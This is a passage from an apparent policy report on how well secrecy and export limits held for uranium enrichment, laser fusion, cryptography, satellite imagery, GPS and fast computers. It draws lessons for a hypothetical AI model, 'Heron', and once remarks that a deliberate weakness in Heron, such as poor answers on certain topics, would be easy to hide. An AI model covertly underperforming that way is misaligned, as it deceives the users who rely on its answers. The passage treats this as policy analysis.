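By these figures, access to the American secrets would have saved a country with some industry two or three years, and a country without industry much more time. The contractor's forecasts may have been too high, since fewer than 16 of Union Carbide's own people, starting from the Soviet design, built a working cascade within 15 months.

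Zippe's Virginia report of June 1960 also remained public, and Iraq's centrifuge programme later used a copy. A Commission task force acknowledged around January 1967 that a country might make significant progress using open sources. Burr notes a dispute over whether Khan's help gave Iran a head start, since simpler Zippe-style machines might have served it better. The agreement seems to have delayed the spread of the best machines much more than that of adequate ones.

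### KMS Fusion

In late 1969 the Commission faced the same problem with laser fusion. KMS Industries, a Michigan company, told it about research on firing lasers at tiny pellets of fusion fuel to start a thermonuclear reaction. Its founder, Keeve Siegel, had earlier started Conductron, the maker of the classified radar tiles. KMS hoped to produce energy, but the physics also applied to hydrogen bombs, so the work was secret as soon as the company did it.

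The Commission had just shelved its rule on private data, so it went back to a method from the 1950s, the no-cost contract. The government paid nothing, and the company agreed to treat its own research as classified. The Commission's lawyers had earlier called it "very unorthodox" to govern private people by requiring them to sign contracts. KMS needed the agency's data and goodwill, so it presumably preferred signing to a court fight over an untested law.

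Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the company's subsidiary KMS Fusion, applied for a patent on a fuel pellet in July 1970. The government imposed a secrecy order that October and lifted it four years later. The Patent Office then rejected the application under a law that bars patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. The Energy Department sided with Brueckner, and in June 1980 an appeals court ruled that the pellet had other uses.

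The government therefore kept this part of the method secret for four years, although the company's existence and goal were public. KMS reported fusion neutrons from its pellets in 1974 and later relied largely on government research contracts. It never sold any energy, but nobody else has sold energy from laser fusion either, so its failure is weak evidence about how much secrecy hurts a company.

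### SILEX

SILEX, an Australian process, also uses lasers, but to enrich uranium. Tuned light excites molecules that contain one isotope and leaves the others largely alone, so they can be separated. Silex Systems developed the process in the 1990s, and USEC, the privatised American enrichment company, bought the rights to use it for uranium in 1996. In 2001 the US Energy Department ruled that parts of the process were Restricted Data, even though a private foreign company had invented them. The Australian government, which had agreed to cooperate with the United States on the technology, also protected it.

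Companies continued to trade in SILEX despite its classification. USEC withdrew in 2003, General Electric licensed the technology in 2006, and the US nuclear regulator approved a commercial plant in North Carolina in 2012. General Electric never built the plant, and Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium company Cameco later took over the venture.

The important details of Silex Systems' uranium enrichment process seem to have stayed secret for 25 years, though its existence and purpose have always been public. The company is listed on the Australian stock exchange. It has earned licence fees and development payments, but as of late 2026 no commercial plant sells uranium enriched this way. The weak enrichment market after the 2011 Fukushima accident probably delayed such a plant more than classification did.

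### The Progressive case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had never held a security clearance. The government used the Atomic Energy Act to try to stop it, arguing that an author's original work could still be Restricted Data. On 26 March a federal judge found the law neither too vague nor too broad and issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

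To win the injunction, officials had to explain why the article was dangerous. The Defense Secretary swore that its description of the weapon's basic principles was generally correct. Until then, a reader could not have known whether Morland was right, and government weapons experts normally refuse to confirm or deny such articles. Scientists at two national laboratories complained that the lawsuit itself had disclosed secrets.

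In September 1979 a newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained similar information. The government dropped its suit, and the magazine printed the article. The injunction had lasted about six months and cost the defendants around $250,000 in legal expenses. Energy officials still told the House committee that the Act had served them well because the court had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that it "didn't suppress the information."

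The hydrogen bomb design had stayed secret from the public for more than a quarter of a century, but the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all built hydrogen bombs during that time. The design had no commercial market, so secrecy meant no lost sales. The case is better evidence about enforcement. The magazine needed no uranium, licence or contract from the government, so officials could only go to court, and a court order against one publisher could not bind everyone else who had worked out the design.

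### How an industry can be commercial and secret

A company that enriches uranium needs one government licence to build a plant and another to operate it, and the regulator checks how it will protect classified information. If it broke the rules, it could lose its whole business. The government could also limit the number of people who knew the secret. Burr reports that by the end of 1966 no more than 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge technology, compared with about 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

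Secrecy is also easier to keep because the product doesn't reveal how it was made. An electricity company that pays to have its uranium enriched can't learn how the centrifuge's bearings work by testing the fuel. The Navy's antifouling paint is similar in this respect. Selling access to Heron would protect its methods in much the same way, except that customers might distill the model from its outputs, whereas nobody can use enriched uranium to make a centrifuge.

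Companies that already have the technology often want to keep it secret for their own reasons. Urenco's security office objected when the National Security Archive posted a photograph of centrifuges at Almelo, although the picture had circulated for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency removed the photograph from its collection at Urenco's request. State secrecy protects such companies from new competitors, and taxpayers pay part of the cost of enforcing it.

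For about two decades, the American government was essentially the only seller of enriched uranium outside the communist countries. It had spent about $2 billion on its plants and did not have to show investors figures it wanted to keep secret. Public money still supports the private industry that followed. The WISE Uranium Project's *Conversion/Enrichment USA* reports a cost-shared award of about $150 million to a subsidiary of Centrus, USEC's successor. The first stage was to run 16 centrifuges in Ohio and produce 20 kilograms of fuel for advanced reactors.

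## Did secrecy hold for cryptography once there was a market for it?

Cryptography, the craft of writing messages that only the intended reader can understand, is harder to control than uranium enrichment. Enriching uranium required a plant, a licence and a lot of money, so officials knew whom to watch. A mathematician needs none of these to invent a cipher on paper, and a programmer can send a working copy abroad in seconds.

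According to declassified lectures that the NSA gave its staff in 1981, the agency had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970. Many governments designed their own machines, and a few companies, notably in Switzerland, sold to the rest. Then American companies began selling devices to foreign governments and to oil companies with industrial secrets to protect. Banks were losing money to computer fraud, and a 1974 privacy law required federal agencies to protect the personal records in their computers.

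### What the banks needed

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Coppersmith (1994), who helped design IBM's system, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that a thief who tapped the wire could record the computer's message telling a cash machine to pay out, then replay it until the machine was empty. IBM's solution became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977. The sender scrambles a message with a key, a string of 56 ones and zeros, and the reader unscrambles it with the same key.

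A bank can install the same key at both ends of its own wire, but two strangers can't, because anyone who overhears them agreeing on a key can read the messages they send afterward. Armies had a similar problem, since they had to deliver huge quantities of secret keys by hand.

Public-key cryptography lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that an eavesdropper can hear. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose two numbers, 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 4, works out 5⁴ = 625, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, which is also 4. Bob secretly picks 3, works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 10. Alice then raises Bob's 10 to the power of 4, Bob raises Alice's 4 to the power of 3, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 18. The eavesdropper has heard 5, 23, 4 and 10, but needs one of the secret powers to reach 18. He could try every power with numbers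 this small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long the search takes far too much time. Alice and Bob can then use their shared number as the key for an ordinary cipher such as DES.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published this method in 1976. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found another, now called RSA. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. Whoever holds the primes can also use them to sign messages, which lets a bank check who sent a payment order.

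In the 1990s, software companies built these methods into web browsers so that customers could send their card numbers to shops they had never dealt with. Every browser and shop had to use the same method, which would have been impossible if the method were secret.

### The British found it first

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, already had both methods. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls getting the idea from a wartime telephone company report that described how a listener could protect a call by adding noise to the line and then subtracting it. He realised that strangers could communicate securely if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle, but he didn't know enough number theory to make it practical.

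Clifford Cocks, who had just joined the agency, solved the problem in an evening. His secret paper of November 1973, *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, describes essentially the RSA algorithm. Two months later Malcolm Williamson followed with a method based on powers, and then with the scheme that Diffie and Hellman later published.

GCHQ told its allies about the idea and did nothing more with it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says the agency judged it too expensive because the computers of the time would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow. The Americans also undervalued it. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes how an NSA official recorded in October 1976 that the technique was no longer secret. The 1981 lectures still expressed doubt that it was the future, and criticized it for requiring keys of about 1,000 bits and for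 letting a single transmission error ruin a whole message.

Independent rediscovery had therefore taken about six years for the basic idea and three or four for the working methods, without a leak. Diffie and Hellman were working on the same practical problem as GCHQ, the delivery of keys, because computer networks would soon make it a problem for everyone. They also published their idea half-finished, and the MIT group completed it within a year. GCHQ had fewer people to draw on, and Cocks only learned that others had found his method when he read about it in *Scientific American*.

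The agency admitted its part in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Diffie had suspected it much earlier. Ellis wrote a classified memo in 1982 about an evening in a Cheltenham pub when Diffie suddenly asked how he had come to invent the technique. Ellis replied, "that is what you did."

For most of the 24 years that GCHQ is sometimes said to have kept public-key cryptography secret, adversaries could read the method in a journal. The only secret left was that Britain had invented it first, which was of little use to them.

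### A letter, two patents and some grants

The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and open research threatened both jobs. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that it couldn't break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. American codes also had to stay secure for decades. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that some equipment in use around 1980 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing machines to serve until 2030. It also gives the opposing argument that too much secrecy could harm national security, because businesses needed strong ciphers to stop foreign agents from tampering with their data.

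In July 1977, shortly before the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was due to hold a symposium on the new methods, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn it that publishing such work could break the arms export laws, which treated cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative. The IEEE held the symposium anyway, although professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. The government took no action.

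The government's lawyers had good reason to avoid a fight over the export rules. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional where they required private researchers to get approval before publishing cryptographic ideas. The department never released the opinion, but a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations made it public in 1980.

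The government had more power over inventors who applied for patents, because it could impose secrecy orders on them. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received one in April 1978 for a cipher device. The order required him to name everyone to whom he had sent his technical report, but his department's secretary may have sent it to anyone who asked. Newspapers across the country covered the story, and the government withdrew the order in June.

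At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order for a cheap device that scrambled telephone and radio conversations. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an internal history showing that the NSA was divided. Neither its researchers nor the staff who protected American communications wanted to classify the device. One official argued that so much of the technology was already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The Operations directorate disagreed, and the director, Admiral Bobby Inman, sided with it because he thought the agency should err towards secrecy when in doubt.

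The government lifted that order in October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman complained to Congress that the affair had helped them sell the scrambler, since buyers could reason that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good. He was probably right, because an order that becomes public reveals that the invention is strong even while it hides the method.

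Research funding was another way to apply pressure. In 1977 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, agreed to show cryptography proposals to the NSA. In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman it would not fund parts of his proposal. The next day Inman called him to say the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman refused, partly because he feared the agency might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected. The foundation gave him the grant in December, on condition that he report anything that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing it. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

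The 1981 lectures describe research funding as a promising but largely unused form of leverage. The government paid for nearly all serious academic research on cryptography, but the officials who handed out the money mostly came from universities and sympathised with the researchers.

### Voluntary review before publication

Inman wanted legal authority over cryptography like the authority that existed over nuclear research. According to the lectures, the agency's attempts to draw this comparison were half-hearted because the public saw no comparable danger in ciphers.

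The NSA settled for persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed.

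Under the system it recommended, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply. Davida, a member, dissented because he thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge usable in real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

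By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. The system put little burden on researchers, but there is little sign that it kept anything important secret. MIT sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and to other experts for comment at the same time, so copies would already have been circulating by the time the agency objected. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through.

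Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the scheme. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. They published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a government agency understood every paper. AI research is very different, with many thousands of papers a year.

### Export controls on key length

Companies were easier to control than professors. The lectures say commercial equipment was not the agency's biggest problem, because it needed export licences and industry had little interest in publishing ways to break ciphers. But this control hurt the companies, and hurt them more as the market grew.

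An attacker can try to break encryption by testing every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, which a group of ordinary computers could search in the 1990s. There are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys, and nobody can search every 128-bit key. American companies could sell encryption with keys of any length at home, but the government limited the key length of what they could export.

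| From | What companies could generally export without a full licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit keys, in two approved ciphers |
| End of 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to build a way for the government to recover them |
| End of 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length after a single technical review, but not to embargoed countries, and with some limits on sales to foreign governments |

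Banks won early exceptions to the export controls and could use 56-bit DES abroad. Software companies mostly had to write two versions of a product or sell the weaker one to everyone. Netscape, whose browser opened the web to shopping, used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. Banisar's *Stopping Science* argues that the government also used export law to influence domestic policy.

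The weak version soon proved embarrassingly easy to break. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days using computers he already had access to. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. A few months later the government let companies freely export encryption with 56-bit keys.

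Nobody measured well how many sales the companies lost. Industry lobbyists forecast tens of billions of dollars in losses by 2000, but they wanted the controls gone. Foreign customers could buy strong encryption from non-American suppliers, which undermined the policy because the customers whose messages the NSA most wanted to read had the strongest reason to switch.

In 2015, fifteen years after the export rules had gone, researchers found that the weakness those rules created still exposed ordinary users. Many websites still accepted the short public keys, 512 bits long, that companies had once added for export. An attacker could trick a modern browser into using one and then break it with about $100 of rented computing.

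### PGP, the Clipper chip and Daniel Bernstein

Officials had even less power over free software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt email with public keys. Copies soon reached other countries. Programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the next version, which used a 128-bit cipher designed in Zurich. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT's press had published the program's code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, and volunteers abroad later scanned the printed code of a newer version.

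In 1993 the Clinton administration tried offering strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. The Clipper chip, for telephones, used an 80-bit key and a secret cipher, Skipjack, that the NSA designed. Government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split in two, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994. Each chip sent a short identifying field so that police would know which key to fetch, but only a 16-bit checksum protected that field. A user could try tens of thousands of fake fields until the chip accepted one, then talk with strong encryption that the government could not open. National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) describes the scheme as effectively dead by 1996. Blaze's discovery hurt it, as did customers' reluctance to buy a product whose maker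 had announced that a third party held the keys. Customers also could not check the chip's cipher, Skipjack, for themselves, because it was classified until 1998.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him that it was a munition and that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that computer code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing took place, the government issued rules that let people publish encryption code after notifying officials.

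As with secrecy orders, the government changed its policy before a higher court could settle the question. The lawsuit was probably only one reason. Software companies had strong support in Congress, and foreign competitors were selling products that American companies could not. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) reports that the NSA itself came to support looser controls in the late 1990s, and that it quietly worked to improve the security of domestic networks.

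### The attack that IBM kept to itself

Some secrets lasted much longer, even though customers had bought the products involved and could examine them. The government published the whole DES cipher because many manufacturers had to build compatible devices. IBM kept secret only the reasons for the cipher's design.

Those reasons would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker gets someone to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen. At each of its sixteen stages, DES combines part of the message with part of the key using XOR (written ⊕), an operation that cancels itself out. If the messages in a pair are a and b, and the key is k, then (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key. DES then feeds the result into fixed tables, which produce some differences more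 often than others. By collecting enough pairs that show the expected pattern, the attacker can work back to the key.

IBM's team knew about a code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the tables in DES to resist it. As a result, an attacker needs about 160 trillion chosen messages to break DES this way, which makes the method impractical. Many other ciphers had no such protection. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret so that the United States would not lose its advantage in breaking them.

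Outsiders analysed the tables and worked out several of IBM's rules, but the technique did not appear in print until Sean Murphy published it in 1990, followed by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir. Shortly before their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to press, Biham and Shamir added a remark that Coppersmith had just told them his team had known of the method in 1974. The secret had lasted about sixteen years, several times longer than GCHQ kept its working methods secret.

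The silence led critics to suspect that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in DES, and Coppersmith did not explain in detail until 1994 that the undisclosed reasons for its design were to strengthen it. In the 1981 lectures, the speaker says the agency was not breaking DES, but when he imagines being asked whether it could, he answers, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." A yes or a no would have revealed something to other countries about the limits of American code-breaking. DES was the reverse of a commercial AI model in that its method was public, but outsiders could only guess how strong it was against the best attacker.

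### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments around the world. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), describes how American intelligence at first used the company with the consent of its Swedish owner. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly became its joint owners. The company exported "weak" machines, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with a realistic effort. The BND left at the end of 1993, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

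People suspected the company long before there was proof. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, and after his release he publicly questioned who owned the company. The Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without finding out who did. Swiss foreign intelligence already knew. From autumn 1993 it had obtained technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too, and *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) notes that the service did not tell the responsible minister. Swissinfo reports that the government's current ministers learned of the affair only in autumn 2019. In February 2020, after half a century of secrecy, journalists published parts of a leaked history that the American services had written.

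### Why a flaw can outlast a sale

Weak and strong ciphers both produce output that looks like gibberish. A customer can check that a machine encrypts and decrypts his messages, but to learn that its cipher is weak he would have to break it, and a government able to do that might not need to buy its machines from someone else. Customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss company, relied on its reputation and on Swiss neutrality. Like Crypto AG's machines, the Clipper chip gave a government access to its users' messages, but its designers said so openly, and hardly anyone wanted it.

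Companies could not sell public-key cryptography on reputation in the same way. Banks have to connect with one another, so they must all know the method, and they want experts to have attacked it for years before they trust it with money. Secrecy would have removed most of its commercial value, so the method that GCHQ hid was worth very little to anyone until somebody published it.

The market also influenced how many people were looking for each kind of method. Companies and universities funded work on better ciphers because customers would pay for them, so it is not surprising that outsiders found the public-key methods within a few years. There was much less demand for ways of breaking ciphers, and fewer people had a reason to publish them. The methods behind Heron, Larkfield's imaginary model, are more like public-key cryptography than IBM's attack. Every rival is searching for a stronger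 model because customers will pay for one, so Larkfield should not expect to keep its methods secret for sixteen years, even if nobody leaks them. A deliberate weakness in Heron, such as poor answers on certain topics, would be easier to keep secret, since few customers would know where to look.

The Swiss parliamentary committee believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to Switzerland's own authorities. It thinks it mattered that Swiss officials could test the equipment and even influence its design, which they could do only because the company developed and built it in Switzerland.

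## What happened to limits on satellite images, satellite navigation and fast computers?

Crypto AG's customers did not know that their machines were weak, but in the 1990s the US government limited three other technologies openly. Civilians could buy satellite pictures, navigate with the Global Positioning System (GPS) and export computers, and it was publicly known that better performance existed. The government reserved the best for itself or for buyers it approved, so it was guarding only access, one of the four layers of secrecy.

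None of the three limits survived in its original form. Officials often justify loosening or dropping such limits by citing foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get an equivalent product from a supplier outside the restricting country. That explains the change for satellite images fairly well. Foreign suppliers mattered less for GPS and computers, because users and buyers mostly got around those limits with equipment already on general sale.

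### How sharp a picture a company could sell

A satellite picture with a resolution of 1 metre shows each square metre of ground as one dot. A car covers about eight dots at that resolution and more than a hundred at 25 centimetres. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 let the Commerce Department license private satellites. In March 1994 the Clinton administration decided to let American companies sell high-resolution pictures abroad, partly because French and Russian suppliers were already in the market.

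The licences limited the resolution of the images a company could sell to about 1 metre at first, later to 50 centimetres, and from 2014 to 25 centimetres. Owners of satellites that took sharper pictures had to reduce the resolution for every customer except the US government. Agencies settled many of the licence conditions among themselves and told only the licence holders.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce agency that issues the licences, replaced these rules in 2020 and explained why in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). The limits had largely protected national security at first, because American companies were often the only source of such data. No private imaging satellites existed in 1992. By 2006, NOAA counted 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. In the next 14 years, foreign operators launched or planned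 more than 250 others, and more than 40 other countries came to have imaging satellites.

The limits on satellite images hurt American radar companies most. Radar satellites build a picture from the echoes of their own radio pulses, so they work at night and through cloud. American licences stopped companies from selling radar images finer than 50 centimetres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 24 centimetres. If NOAA had relaxed the limit only after foreign companies passed it, American companies could have been "no better than tied for first place". The agency also suspected that strict rules had led some operators to set up abroad, so the limits may have created some of the foreign supply that made them ineffective.

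In 2019 NOAA had proposed to sort satellites by the risk they posed. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule asks instead who else offers the same data:

| Tier | Who else offers equivalent data | What the government can require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside American licensing, such as a foreign company | Only what statutes demand |
| 2 | Only other American licence holders | The company must also limit its imaging when the government orders it to ("shutter control") |
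| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus custom conditions for a year, with two possible extensions of a year each |

Conditions on a Tier 3 satellite can last longer than three years only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State asks. The government is supposed to use that time to learn how to protect itself, for instance by changing how it operates, before foreigners acquire the same ability. When a foreign supplier catches up with a Tier 2 satellite, officials can move it to Tier 1. This rule allows the sale of dangerous data whenever a foreign supplier sells the same data. NOAA answers that it could not have prevented the harm anyway.

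Under a rule like this, Larkfield could face temporary restrictions on Heron while no other company offered an equal model. Most of these restrictions would end once a foreign company offered one. But AI models are harder to compare than satellites, because two models that are equally good at programming may differ widely in biology, while officials can compare satellites by resolution. NOAA also counts data as available only if someone other than a government can readily obtain them, so under the same test a foreign model that its maker kept for internal use would not count.

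Congress had applied a similar test to pictures of Israel long before. A 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, bars American companies from selling satellite pictures of the country that are more detailed than those available from commercial sources. For years officials set this limit at 2 metres. They changed it to 40 centimetres only in 2020, although foreign companies had long been selling pictures sharper than 2 metres. A restriction tied to foreign availability can therefore remain long after foreign companies have caught up, if officials are slow to recognise it.

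### Withholding pictures of the Iran war

The 2020 rule removed most limits on resolution and was still the basis of the licensing regulations in August 2026. By then the government had also kept pictures off the market by asking companies to withhold them. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Planet Labs, a Californian imaging company, began delaying its pictures of the Middle East by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers by email that it would withhold them indefinitely because the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, Reuters reported (Shakil, 2026). Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* adds that the policy covered pictures taken since 9 March.

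Officials feared that Iran was using commercial pictures to choose targets. They made a request rather than issuing a shutter-control order, which the 2020 rule no longer allowed for satellites with foreign equivalents. A request was probably enough. Vantor, another American company, had already restricted its pictures and described this as its own policy. In a New York Times opinion piece written with the journalist Zach Toombs, the researcher Ollie Ballinger points out that the US government is these companies' largest customer. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises the opinion piece.

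The restriction seems to have limited journalists more than Iran. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, told Ballinger and Toombs that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Iranian state-affiliated media published satellite pictures of damaged American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against free images from a European public programme. The newspaper found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

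Early in the war, before the restrictions, commercial pictures showed more damage to American bases than the administration acknowledged. Withholding such pictures may have protected troops, but it also spared officials some embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Planet Labs began to restore access in the summer, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but had restored only part of it by November.

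Foreign supply can also change. By mid-July, according to Kelevitch, the European Union's export-control system had delayed pictures of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic protest from Washington. An allied government can close a gap in this way, but Washington has no such influence over Chinese companies. The affair also gave customers a reason to find other suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, built with a Finnish company. In August Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have imaging satellites. Kelevitch thinks this was partly because the war had shown the risk of relying on others for pictures, but notes that the Saudis passed over the Emirates' better satellites for political reasons.

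### The deliberately degraded GPS signal

A GPS satellite broadcasts the time. A receiver compares the moment a signal left with the moment it arrived and multiplies the difference by the speed of light:

distance = speed of light × travel time

A satellite navigation receiver uses its distances from four satellites to work out its three coordinates and the error in its own cheap clock. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so an error of 100 billionths of a second in a satellite's clock makes the measured distance wrong by about 30 metres.

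From 1990, under a policy called Selective Availability, the Defense Department added errors to the GPS timing signals that only military receivers could remove. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres and, by SpaceRef's account, military ones to about 20.

Civilians soon learned to correct the error by comparing two receivers, a method called differential correction. For example, a station at an exactly surveyed spot might measure its distance to a satellite as 20,000,060 metres when the true distance is 20,000,000. The station then broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres for that satellite. A fishing boat nearby receives the same faulty signal, so it can subtract 60 metres from its own measurement, and it can apply the station's corrections for the other satellites in view in the same way. The method also removes natural errors, such as delays in the upper atmosphere, so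 a corrected civilian receiver could be more accurate than an uncorrected military one.

By 1996 the US Coast Guard was broadcasting such corrections along the American coast, which cut errors to below 10 metres and helped the public get around Selective Availability, the government's own restriction. The method works only within a few hundred kilometres of a station, but anyone with a good receiver, a surveyed spot and a radio could set one up. Selective Availability therefore gave the military an advantage over capable users for perhaps five or six years, and for longer over people far from any station.

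In March 1996 President Clinton promised to stop degrading civilian GPS signals by 2006. He did so at midnight on 1 May 2000, announcing in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) that civilian positions would become up to ten times more accurate. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) gave the expected error as within 12 metres 95% of the time and within 6 metres half the time.

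The commercial argument for turning off Selective Availability was strong. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) counted more than 4 million users and expected the market to grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion within three years. Foreign competition may have mattered too, since Russia had its own system and Europe was considering one. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reported rumours that Clinton wanted to undercut the Europeans, divide officials at a radio conference in Istanbul, or help Vice President Gore's election campaign.

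The military reason probably determined the timing. The Defense Secretary recommended the change, and threat assessments found that it would do little harm to national security. The armed forces had also shown that they could deny GPS signals in one region without affecting the rest of the world, so they could stop restricting millions of harmless users all the time and still restrict access in an emergency. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the degrading feature. *Selective Availability*, a page on the official GPS website, describes this as making the 2000 decision permanent.

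### Computers that outgrew their export limits

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes a time when controlling fast computers was fairly simple. There were only a few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them. Japan was the other important producer, and in 1984 the US and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their sales. Both countries also belonged to CoCom, a committee of Western allies that could stop a member from exporting to the Soviet bloc.

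The allies' agreement weakened after the Cold War. When Washington raised the limit in its agreement with Japan in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own limit by less. CoCom closed in 1994, and the arrangement that replaced it let a member sell a product that another member had refused to sell.

The United States required an export licence for any computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 the threshold depended on the buyer's country, and the later figures below are for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

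| Announced or adopted | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government raised the threshold seven times in ten years, to almost a thousand times its original level. Military buyers in those countries faced a lower threshold, 2,000 MTOPS from 1996, until the government dropped the distinction in 2000.

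Ordinary chips drove most of the increases in the threshold. In 2004 a new desktop computer ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule. The last increase was reportedly a response to Intel's Itanium chip. One Itanium reached 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000, exactly the new threshold. Under the old limit, American companies would have needed a licence to sell standard business equipment.

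Customers could also build a fast computer by clustering, which means linking slower machines so that each works on part of a problem. An export limit applied to each machine separately could not prevent this. Under a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, a buyer could legally import twenty machines of 1,000 each. The cluster would run below their combined 20,000 MTOPS because the machines spend time waiting for one another's results, but for many problems it would easily outperform any single machine the buyer could import.

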